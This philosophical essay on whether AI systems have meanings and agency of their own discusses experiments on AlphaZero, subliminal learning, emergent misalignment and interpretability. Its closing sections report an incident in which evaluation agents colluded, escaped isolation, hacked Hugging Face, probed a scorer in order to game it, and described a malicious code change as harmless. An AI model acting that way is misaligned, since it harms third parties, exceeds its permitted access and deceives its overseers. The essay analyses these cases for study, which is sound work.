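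Bickhard's rule is too simple for much human thought. If a hiker avoids a valley because she wrongly believes there is a bear in it, and so escapes a flood, her belief saved her life but was still false. Bickhard could say that a belief's correctness depends on how beliefs of that kind usually help, not on one lucky result. But the belief that Neptune has moons is true, and it will probably never affect the believer's survival. A defender can reply that survival gives creatures their first, simple meanings, and that language later extends them to things like planets. This is plausible, but it also leaves open the possibility that a language model could use the meanings people have developed without first getting simple ones from survival.

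Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, also requires a standard but doesn't tie it to biology. He thinks a system means something only if it has beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself, however they arose biologically or socially. In his main example, a person carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs he can't read. The copyist is conscious and has a goal, but the signs mean nothing to him.

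Krzanowski uses the example to show that consciousness is not enough for meaning, but it also shows that having something at stake is not enough. A copyist whose jailer will feed him only when every line is perfect has a great deal to lose, but he still doesn't know whether the text describes a harvest or a funeral. Enactivists can accept this by saying that a stake is necessary but not sufficient. Krzanowski doubts that today's language models are answerable to the truth in the right way, because their training rewards them for likely text. He allows that a more complex organisation might supply what they lack.

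### The charge of biologism

Hayles calls demands of this kind biologism, because computers, unlike the first cells, have people to maintain them. Her criticism is fair against anyone who says that a thing must be alive to mean something without giving a further reason.

Her opponents give a reason, and several of them don't insist on biology. Bishop and Nasuto allow that a non-biological system could in principle have the organisation they describe. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses an enactive proposal for artificial agents with *sensorimotor autonomy*, meaning stable patterns of sensing and moving that sustain themselves and provide a basis for values. A rough human analogy is a man who runs every morning, which helps him sleep well and wake early enough to run again. Staying up late threatens the habit but not his life. If patterns like this are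 enough, a robot might have something at stake without a metabolism.

Hayles has to answer the argument about error. A response can be wrong only by some standard, and for a living thing survival could provide one. For the orchard control system, the standard comes from its designed purpose. Heating the trees on a warm night is a mistake, but only because the farmer is paying for the fuel, so the system is in the same position as the vending machine. Hayles can accept this, because she claims only that machines make meaning in partnership with people. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks a machine's meaning is independent of people.

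In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) give another reply to the claim that only living things have motives of their own. They argue that a bacterium follows rules as much as a computer program does, because its internal state and the forces acting on it determine what it does. If evolution could get from bacteria to creatures for which things have meaning, then following rules doesn't make meaning impossible.

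Botelho and colleagues also wrote a program that begins with no information about its own goals or abilities. It observes its actions, such as moving a block, and works out what each action requires and what it changes. From this it infers which results its behaviour seems to aim at, then assesses each action by what it contributed to them. They call this *cold* first-person meaning, because the program has information about what is important to it without feeling anything. They say they are interested in importance, not in how a symbol comes to refer to an object.

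An enactivist can answer that the program has a description of a goal but no stake in reaching it, since it is no worse off if the block ends up in the wrong place. The argument about bacteria is harder to dismiss, because enactivists must say which physical difference between a cell and a computer matters. They say that a cell keeps producing itself, so the disagreement is again about whether meaning requires self-production.

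### Machines that can die

An artificial system could change an enactivist's mind if it made and repaired its own parts, without the chemistry of living cells, and responded to signs in ways that helped it survive. By enactivists' own account, that would be a good reason to say that signs had meaning for it. No one has yet built a machine that clearly does this and also uses language.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) proposes a possible step in that direction, an artificial agent that has a body, is mortal and learns to use language through experiences that have consequences for it. The paper takes three conditions from an enactive account by Birhane and McGann. A single agent must have a body, take part in linguistic exchanges with others, and be *precarious*, which means that its continued existence is not guaranteed. According to the paper, language agents without bodies, which use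 language strategically, meet only the second condition, and computer models of self-producing systems meet only the other two.

Such an agent might not satisfy Deacon even if it learned to use words well. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* defines a body as a continuing organisation with its own states, limits on what it can do and a traceable history, but doesn't require the agent to make its own parts. If engineers write the rule that ends the agent's existence, Deacon could say they have imposed one more constraint, as video game designers do when they decide how many blows will kill a character. An enactivist who requires only a continuing pattern that can fail would have more reason to be satisfied.

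Today's chatbots don't come close to meeting the enactivists' conditions. The enactivist paper *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that language models are not linguistic agents, but that conversations with them still involve a distributed form of sense-making, which it calls *susceptive*. The user has to do more to keep the conversation meaningful than she would with another person. When the hospital's patient asks the chatbot about her tablet, for instance, only she will feel ill if the advice is bad.

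People who think a system can have meanings even when nothing is at stake for it could also change their minds, but they would need an argument that no state can be wrong by a standard of its own unless something is at stake for the system. Bickhard's argument is a serious attempt, but it doesn't explain the belief about Neptune. Enactivists should reconsider if a system with nothing at stake turned out to have internal states that could be wrong by a standard nobody had set.

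## Experiments on words and concepts that no one supplied

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, has nothing at stake in a game of chess, but it plays better than any person. Like the Go program AlphaGo Zero, it taught itself without studying human games. If it developed ideas that no player had, those ideas would bear on the content question of whether machines mean the same things as people. Experiments on language models also bear on this question, because they have found preferences, word uses and internal states that nobody deliberately put there.

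Each result can be read in two ways. The *continuity* reading is that the machine has extended or rearranged meanings that came from people. The *independence* reading is that the machine has some meanings that don't depend on anyone's intentions, words or interpretations.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something that helps with a task and contains no irrelevant information. Inside AlphaZero's network, a chess position becomes a long list of numbers, *z*. They assumed that a concept corresponds to another list, *v*, and that a position has more of the concept the larger *v*·*z* is (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). The search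 for new concepts went as follows:

1. They chose positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version could expect to score about 68 per cent against the weaker one.
2. AlphaZero examines possible continuations before it moves. For each position, they took the line of play it preferred and several that it rejected.
3. They looked for a *v* such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) They also kept the numbers in *v* small overall, which sets most of them to zero.
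4. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and checked whether it found the right moves in new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
5. They tested the remaining concepts for novelty and dropped another 27.1 per cent.

The novelty test used the network's responses to 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions of variation and the human games 7,857, although the positions themselves varied about equally. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its *v* better than those from human games did. But both sets of responses came from AlphaZero's own network, and a grandmaster might know an idea well even if it left little trace in the network's responses to human games.

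The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
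| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so these percentages amount to about 13 correct answers out of 52 in total before and 24 out of 52 after. Every player improved, but Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that studied other puzzles, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles in the last stage or from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

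One puzzle shows what a new concept might look like. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first attacked from g5 to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, so in one line it is worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Chess players already know about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues think the potentially new element is a planned sacrifice for long-term position that depends on the earlier provocation. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept at first and two afterwards.

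Someone who favours continuity can point out that people invented chess and decided what counts as winning. When Schut and colleagues compared the concept in this puzzle with concepts that people had already labelled, they found it was closely related to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. AlphaZero may have combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar order. Someone who favours independence can reply that no player or programmer supplied this combination, and that AlphaZero used it before anyone looked for it. The grandmasters' success doesn't count against this reply, because people can learn a concept they didn't invent.

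Schut and colleagues tied the plans to specific patterns inside the network. They also showed that strengthening such a pattern can improve AlphaZero's play on puzzles that call for the corresponding concept, which suggests that the network uses these patterns. They tested this on themes that people had already named, such as vacating a square for another piece, so the result supports the method more directly than it supports any particular new concept. The teaching stage kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on ideas that nobody could learn.

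### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one language model can pass a preference to another through text that never mentions it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the same basic design:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
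2. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

After training, the student often names cats more than it did before, and one reply began "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups this with other cases in which a human reader, or a language model acting as a judge, finds little or no trace of the preference in the training data.

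Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different random weights, and they had a mathematical reason to expect this. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a little training on cats shifts the teacher's weights by *d*. This changes the teacher's answers to number prompts by about *Jd*, where *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to copy those answers with a squared-error penalty, its weights move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this movement and the teacher's shift is a positive multiple of *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So copying the numbers can push the student towards the teacher's cat training but never away from it. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so this guarantee no longer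 holds.

Later work has shown that a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. They compared the probability each student gave to the target animal with the probability given by control students, which had learned from numbers generated by a teacher with no added preference.

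| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lower percentages are far above chance. But most of the gains between different models were small, and the largest ones in Pythia often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues mainly tested preferences for animals, in models much smaller than today's chatbots.

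It is still unclear what in the numbers carries the preference. If each number stood for something, as in a code, shuffling the lists might leave some of the message intact. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers, or paraphrasing the data, destroyed the effect in earlier studies. Tang and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. Students trained on these artificial lists still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. So in at least some models, much of the signal is just that a teacher with a certain preference uses some numbers more often than others.

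Researchers have also looked for the signal inside the models. In an experiment described in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), they gave the teacher its preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Part of that pattern later appeared in the student, in the layers where they had added it to the teacher.

The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, about 9 per cent of an untrained Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, this rose to 50 per cent when the test used the same standard system prompt as the training, but only to 13 per cent with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the student's weights instead of training a small set of extra weights (LoRA). Tang and colleagues did get the effect by adjusting all the weights, so using LoRA matters less than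 Nief and colleagues' title suggests.

The numbers could carry information about the teacher model's preference for cats without being about cats or that preference. Similarly, if a boy recites his times tables after a teacher from Glasgow and picks up her accent, a linguist could learn from his recitation where she grew up, but "seven eights are fifty-six" is still about multiplication. On Millikan's theory, for example, the numbers would be about the preference only if they existed because they passed it on, and that isn't why they exist.

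This result is fairly easy to explain on the continuity reading. A researcher wrote, in English, that the teacher loves cats, and the student later produced English text expressing a liking for cats. The numbers were only an unusual route between the two. The independence reading is stronger on the route itself, which nobody designed and which people would not have noticed even if they had read every line of the training data. That is good evidence that machines can influence one another in ways people can't see, but much weaker evidence that they communicate meaning to one another.

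### The same insecure code for a different purpose

What people write in the training data can affect a model's answers on subjects the data doesn't mention. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw. The examples didn't mention harming people, but when the researchers asked the trained model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes wrote that it wanted to hurt people or take over the world.

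How often this happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the most informative part of the study, a pair of controls. Training on secure code did not produce the broad bad behaviour. Neither did training on the insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes, as a lecturer might ask for a faulty login page to show a class how attackers get in. The insecure code was the same, and only the request had changed. **The purpose expressed in the data therefore affects what the model learns.** If the model had learned only from the code, both sets of insecure code should have had the same effect.

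Later studies suggest that the two versions differ in degree. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) says that the teaching request removed most of the effect in the original study. It also cites Dickson's work on open models, where the teaching version produced less bad behaviour than the ordinary insecure code but more than the model showed before training. Its own measurements showed no clear order between the two versions.

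Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose an explanation for the control. They reproduced the original result, then added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. When tested without the line, the model gave far fewer bad answers on unrelated subjects but still wrote insecure code. A line that described a habit of slipping errors into code also worked, but a similar line that mentioned only writing code did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model's general behaviour less when something in the example already accounts for the bad code, as a lecturer's request would.

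The explanation does not fully account for the results. Models trained with the extra line could still show broad bad behaviour when given a prompt such as "You write insecure code", and Tan and colleagues saw similar patterns in models trained on the teaching requests. The teaching context may therefore partly hide the behaviour instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues also found that training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for "out-of-tune recorder solos", produced broad bad behaviour, while training on popular tastes did not. The unpopular tastes express no obvious malicious purpose, but the researchers guess that the model responds to them as signs of ill will.

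The main effect also depends heavily on the model and on how long it trains. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They had models complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. When the broad behaviour appeared, the models had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average. Stopping the training early usually prevented the behaviour, so a model can learn to write insecure code without learning to make threats.

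The teaching control is the best evidence for continuity in any of these studies. The change in the model depended on whether it was putting a flaw in a classroom exercise or slipping one into a customer's program, and only someone familiar with human purposes would see much difference between the two. The threats also recognisably resembled the many that people have written.

The result doesn't support Deacon's view that a computer expresses its programmers, though. Betley and colleagues assembled both sets of examples for the same scientific reason, and they wanted neither set to produce a model that makes threats. Their purpose stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed. The behaviour depended on the purpose expressed in the words of the request, even though no real lecturer needed the code. This fits the view that a model inherits its meanings from public language.

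Nobody decided to connect faulty programs with threats of violence, so the network seems to have made this connection itself, as a defender of independence can argue. But people already understood both concepts, so only the connection between them is new.

### Old words with new uses

Many language models now write out some reasoning before they answer. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, reported in September 2025 that one model used ordinary words in unusual ways in its written reasoning. The text is in English, but a person can read every word and still be unsure what it means.

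A model can use a word oddly without giving it a new meaning. Suppose a model's reasoning often contains the word "harvest" where a person would write "check the sum again". The word might have a consistent function. If so, the model should redo the sum after writing it. The rest of the reasoning should stay much the same if an experimenter replaces "harvest" with "check", but change if she replaces it with "skip". Or the word might be an empty habit, like a nervous speaker's "basically", and removing it would make no difference. We can't tell which is true from the report of odd wording alone.

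Even if a model regularly used a word in a new way, people could disagree about what the word meant. Green holds that a model's words have their usual English meanings, so for him "harvest" would still mean gathering crops, and the model would be using the wrong word. Someone who thinks meaning depends on what a word does in the system would say that "harvest" means checking. The history of English supports continuity here, since people often give old words new uses, as they did when they called a computer's pointing device a mouse. But when people do this, other speakers take up the new use and correct those who get it wrong. If a model's new use developed during training without anyone noticing, no community of speakers agreed to it, and this part of the finding supports independence.

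### Words a model has not yet written

An experimenter can also swap words inside a network, before any of them appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer of the network, they measured how a small change in its internal numbers would affect the network's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

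*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list of numbers in layer *l* at position *t* in the text, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying *h*(*l*, *t*) by *J*ₗ and decoding the result as if it came from the final layer ranks words by how strongly the internal state tends to make the model write them. The averaging separates what a state generally disposes the model to say from the state's effect in one particular sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the *Jacobian lens*.

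Researchers gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word was in neither the question nor the answer. They then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and left the rest of the network's activity alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials with the smallest of three models and in 70 per cent with each of the other two.

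Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the pattern for "ant" simply has some "6" mixed into it. They swapped the numbers directly and compared where in the network each kind of swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the network first arrives at the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. Similarly, when they gave a model the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

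A model can use the same internal pattern to answer several kinds of question. When researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

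These results bear on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that language models lack the attitudes a speaker needs. When a model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line, which ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's internal state, the line ended with "the morning light". The internal state therefore influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This is more than one would expect from the system Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, which picks each token by frequency, but it falls short of a belief about what "fight" means.

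Other processing seems to bypass these word-like states. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Another test used text with lines of regular width. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared in the lens, and swapping one for another changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they only asked the model to continue the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, with no number words in the lens.

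The part of the network's activity that the lens can put into words never accounts for more than a tenth of the total variation. Variation doesn't measure meaning, so this doesn't show that the rest is full of thoughts that people have no words for. A loud hum can take up most of a recording and contain no speech. The line-width example shows that at least some of the activity outside the lens concerns something ordinary.

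The lens also can't show whether models have concepts without names. It describes every state in the model's vocabulary, which came from human text, and mostly in single tokens. It would therefore return human words even for a concept that no human word names, so finding human words is little evidence that all of a model's content is human.

The swaps give better support to continuity. When "China" replaces "France", the rest of the network responds much as an English speaker would to the new word, with the right capital and continent. The network learned those connections from what people wrote about the two countries. The swaps also support independence, because the states have these effects inside the network before any word appears, and had them before Gurnee and colleagues built a tool to look for them. If a state with this role is about France at all, that counts against the idea that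 meaning enters only when somebody reads the output.

### Unforeseen, unreadable and independent content

A machine's content could be separate from people in three ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. These findings together are therefore not enough to conclude that machines have meanings of their own.

*Unforeseen* content is content that nobody expected or chose. The experiments are strong evidence that AI systems contain it, since no one planned AlphaZero's provocation on g5 or the link between insecure code and threats. But unforeseen content can still come entirely from people. If a committee bans animals from a library without thinking of guide dogs, the ban on guide dogs still follows from the words its members wrote.

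*Unreadable* content is content that people can't make out. The number lists are the clearest example of something people can't read by looking, but it is doubtful whether they have content or only carry a statistical trace. Researchers could also reproduce part of the effect once they had measured how often each number occurred. Grandmasters found AlphaZero's plans hard to see until they studied the solutions. These experiments are good evidence that people can miss what is going on in a machine, but they provide no evidence of content that people could never understand. The methods would probably not detect such content, because Schut and colleagues kept only what a student could learn and Gurnee and colleagues looked for what a model could say. Unreadable content also wouldn't have to be independent of people. Nobody today can read Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but Cretans wrote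 it and presumably meant something by it.

*Independent* content would be about something without relying on what people intend, say or interpret. None of the five studies establishes that an AI system has such content. AlphaZero comes closest, because it learned without human games and its internal states guided its moves with no one watching. Those states have effects without an interpreter, but so does the voltage in a seat-belt circuit when it switches on the warning light, as everyone in the dispute about that circuit agreed. The experiments don't settle what gives states their content, so they don't show whether a state is *about* a weak pawn or merely causes good moves.

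These experiments would come closer to settling whether the meaning in an AI system is separate from that of the people who build, deploy and run it if one of the systems had made a mistake by a standard that people had not set. AlphaZero's plans can fail, but only by the standard of winning a game whose rules people wrote. If a student model trains on numbers from a teacher model that prefers cats and ends up preferring wolves, it has made no mistake by the standard of its training, which was only to continue the numbers as its teacher did.

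## What each view implies for calling an AI system an agent

A system that could be wrong by a standard of its own, and that everyone agreed had meanings of its own, might still not be an agent. A network that only sorts photographs could have a state that was about stop signs without trying to achieve anything. Conversely, a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around a chair leg is in some sense pursuing a clean floor, even if nothing inside it is about chairs. An argument that a system is an agent because it has meanings of its own therefore needs a further premise connecting meaning to agency.

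De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, think that language models construct meaning from the relations among words in a context, but they call the agency that people sense in a chatbot a "simulacrum". They think users attribute a mind to the chatbot because its answers are fluent and its workings are hidden from them.

### Three kinds of agency

AI companies call a language model an "agent" when it runs inside software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, such as searching the web, running programs and sending messages. This use of the word leaves open whether the system is an agent in any of three more demanding senses.

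*Thin agency* is goal-directed behaviour that adapts to circumstances, and the vacuum cleaner has a little of it. *Intentional agency* is acting on one's own beliefs and aims, as a dog does when it scratches at the door because it wants to go out. *Moral agency* is being answerable for what one does, so that others can fairly ask for one's reasons and give praise or blame. A two-year-old who pulls the cat's tail to make it miaow is an intentional agent, but he isn't answerable for it as an adult would be.

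Whether an AI system is a thin agent doesn't depend on any view of meaning, because thin agency concerns only how a thing behaves. Whether it is an intentional agent does, because intentional agents have beliefs, and a belief has to be about something. A belief whose content depended entirely on how other people chose to read it would hardly be the agent's own. Anyone who accepts this and thinks machines have only derived meaning must conclude that machines are not intentional agents. But original content isn't enough for intentional agency, since the content also has to guide behaviour towards something the system aims at. Moral agency plausibly requires still more, such as the ability to understand a reason and act on it.

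If beliefs and aims explain an AI system's behaviour well, interpretationists can call it an intentional agent without a separate premise, but they would still need one to call it a moral agent.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people determine its objectives, limits and use. The term attributes thin agency to the system without implying intentions or moral responsibility. The paper also cites a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel as a reason to distrust first impressions of agency. People watched simple shapes move around and described a scene of pursuit, fear and escape.

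### Moral entities and moral agents

The philosopher Deborah Johnson, who later wrote with Verdicchio about AI and values, argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. In outline, her reasoning was:

1. A moral agent's behaviour must come from its own intention to act.
2. A computer's behaviour comes from states that designers build into it and users set going. None of these states is an intention of its own.
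3. Therefore, a computer system is not a moral agent.
4. But designers build the system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, so it has an intentionality that a stone lacks, and keeps it after they have gone home.
5. What the system does to people therefore depends on the intentionality of its designers, its users and the system itself, so any moral assessment has to include the system.

Suppose the pharmacist who wrote the list for the older hospital program left out a drug that irritates the stomach. The program would keep giving patients bad advice after she retired. On Johnson's account, the program is part of what went wrong, but only people can be to blame.

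Johnson's second premise is less secure for trained systems, because nobody builds in their particular states. She could reply that developers intentionally create a system that will acquire such states. This is a good reason to hold the developers responsible, but it doesn't show that the acquired states don't include intentions. To show that, she has to rely on her further claim that a computer's states are not mental states.

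Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent doesn't need mental states. Gabriel and Ghazavi explain the three criteria Floridi and Sanders use. A system is *interactive* if it and its environment can act on each other. It is *autonomous* if it can change its state without responding directly to something outside it. It is *adaptable* if its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. The hospital's chatbot is interactive, because the patient's question affects its reply, which affects what she does. It is less clearly adaptable, since conversations don't alter its weights.

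Whether a system meets the criteria also depends on the level of detail at which someone describes it. To its opponent, a program that learns noughts and crosses seems to change its rules as it improves, but a programmer who can see the learning procedure could say that the program has followed one fixed rule throughout.

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent that meets these criteria is a moral agent if it can do good or harm. They called such an agent *accountable*, meaning that it is the source of the harm and that people may have to modify, isolate or delete it. They distinguished this from *responsibility*, which involves praise and blame, and did not hold mindless systems responsible. Their moral agents are therefore thin agents, and nobody can fairly ask one for its reasons. Their disagreement with Johnson is largely about the term "moral agent". The rest is about whether investigators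 should treat the machine as a source of wrongdoing or go straight to the people behind it.

Floridi later described AI as *agency without intelligence*. He thinks engineers have separated success at a task from any need to understand it, much as a dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what a plate is. Hayles, by contrast, thinks machines interpret and make meaning. Like Floridi, though, she separates agency from responsibility. She writes that computational media "act as ethical agents", while responsibility remains with the people who design, implement and maintain them. Their agreement on this point, despite their disagreement about meaning, is good evidence that a view of machine meaning doesn't by itself settle who is responsible.

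### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these distinctions in practice. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task required an AI agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Under the instructions, any other method counted as failure. OpenAI ran the agents in environments meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

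The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI. They found that the makers of ExploitGym had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

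OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. It calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve their tasks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

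OpenAI and METR describe the motive differently. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI first said in July that the models were trying to get test solutions, and still said in its August report that they looked to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the secret strings for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the strings. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed.

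The two accounts are partly compatible. In his summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer, but that some agents were looking for solutions to specific tasks.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR's evidence for the motive relies heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that this model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was studying. But METR's explanation also accounts for behaviour that would have made no sense if the agents only wanted to steal answers. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the secret strings, in case the scorer noticed, and others risked failing their own tasks to send back information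 about the scorer.

### What the agents' messages meant

The agents wrote their messages in clipped English, and for days their main readers were other agents. Philosophers who think that a model's words inherit their meaning can say that these messages meant what they would mean in English. On this view, the words of the first message formed a request for ideas. This doesn't establish that anyone was asking for help, because the view is about words and leaves open whether the system that produced them had an aim.

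The agents also gave an old word a new use. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the secret string for its task, because they thought the scorer would then disqualify it, and other agents took up this use. Someone who favours independent meaning could say that the agents had their own small speech community. A defender of continuity could answer that people already speak of poisoned data and poisoned evidence.

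The exchange is hard to reconcile with ersatz meaning, the idea that a reader learns from a chatbot by pretending that a competent speaker wrote its words. This could explain how METR's researchers learned from the messages, but not how the agents used them, unless the agents could pretend too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the messages only caused changes in other machines, as signals do in a telephone network. That is possible, but they would still have to explain why the effects matched what an English speaker would expect from the words. If they did so by crediting the agents with beliefs about what the words meant, they would weaken their own case that models lack the attitudes a speaker needs.

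The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah argues that language models have communicative intentions of a weak kind. Grice's speaker wants a hearer to recognise her aim, but a weaker version might require only a state that represents an effect on a reader and guides the writing towards it. Before sending the first request, the agent noted in its reasoning that other agents might be solving the same or related tasks. In another case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as something harmless. If a state representing the description's likely effect on a reader guided the agent's wording, the agent had a communicative intention in this weak sense. Having such an intention would bring the agent closer to intentional agency, but would not make it answerable for the deception.

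For Searle and Deacon, only people at OpenAI could have meant anything by the attack, and those people had told the agents to do something else. Searle and Deacon's best answer is that nobody meant it. The attack was an accident that resulted from OpenAI's test, as when a chainsaw kicks back at its user. An interpretationist would reply that the agents, unlike a chainsaw, misunderstood how their work would be graded. That mistake explains why they kept going when they already had what they needed, so there is good reason to credit them with a false belief.

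But that belief doesn't show the agents had a standard of their own. Their sentences about the scorer were false given what the words mean in English, and their extra work was pointless as judged by a score that people had set. An enactivist would add that failing the test did the agents no harm. On Hayles's view, the agents interpreted their situation and anticipated the scorer's response, but the attack came from the whole network of agents, researchers, rewards and faulty tasks.

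### Behaviour that nobody intended

The fact that OpenAI had not intended the agents to attack anyone doesn't alone show that they had aims of their own in the break-in. Ordinary software also does things its makers didn't intend. A coding error might make a payroll program pay everyone twice in months with five Fridays, and nobody would conclude that the program wanted to pay them more.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, goes further and treats even surprising results, random factors and errors as primarily the outcome of design decisions. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question because developers chose to build randomness into it. He attributes the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012 to complex randomness or error, not to any intention in the machines. When a system doesn't do what its operators want, they correct it, which he takes as another sign that such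 systems are tools.

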